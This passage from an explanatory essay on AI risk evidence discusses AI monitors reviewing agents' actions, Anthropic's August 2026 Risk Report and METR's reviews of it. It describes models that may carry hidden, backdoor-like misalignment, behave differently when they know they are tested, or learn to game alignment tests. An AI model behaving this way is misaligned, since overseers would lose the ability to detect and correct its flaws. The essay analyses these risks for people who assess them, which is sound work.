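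Developers can also look for failures after release, usually by having another AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. This could catch a flaw that both the tests and the repair missed. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such review possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

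### A low risk rating without proof of a repair

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a developer's attempt to make the whole argument for a real model. It concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects the model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the new models, and an assessment of their behavior. It rates each of these as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

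Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they can fail independently. Test awareness could weaken more than one of them at once, because past experience and the new assessment both depend partly on how models behave in tests. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may have underestimated test awareness. It claims that the expected harm is low for severe flaws that appear only in particular contexts, which are the flaws closest to a backdoor. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

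METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

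A model too weak to cause a catastrophe gets a low risk rating whether or not it has a hidden flaw, so the rating is no evidence that alignment training removed one. Better scores on alignment tests don't prove that it did either. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game those tests.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also stops working as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If a later model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its developer will need direct evidence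 about hidden flaws, which the low risk rating for the July models didn't require.
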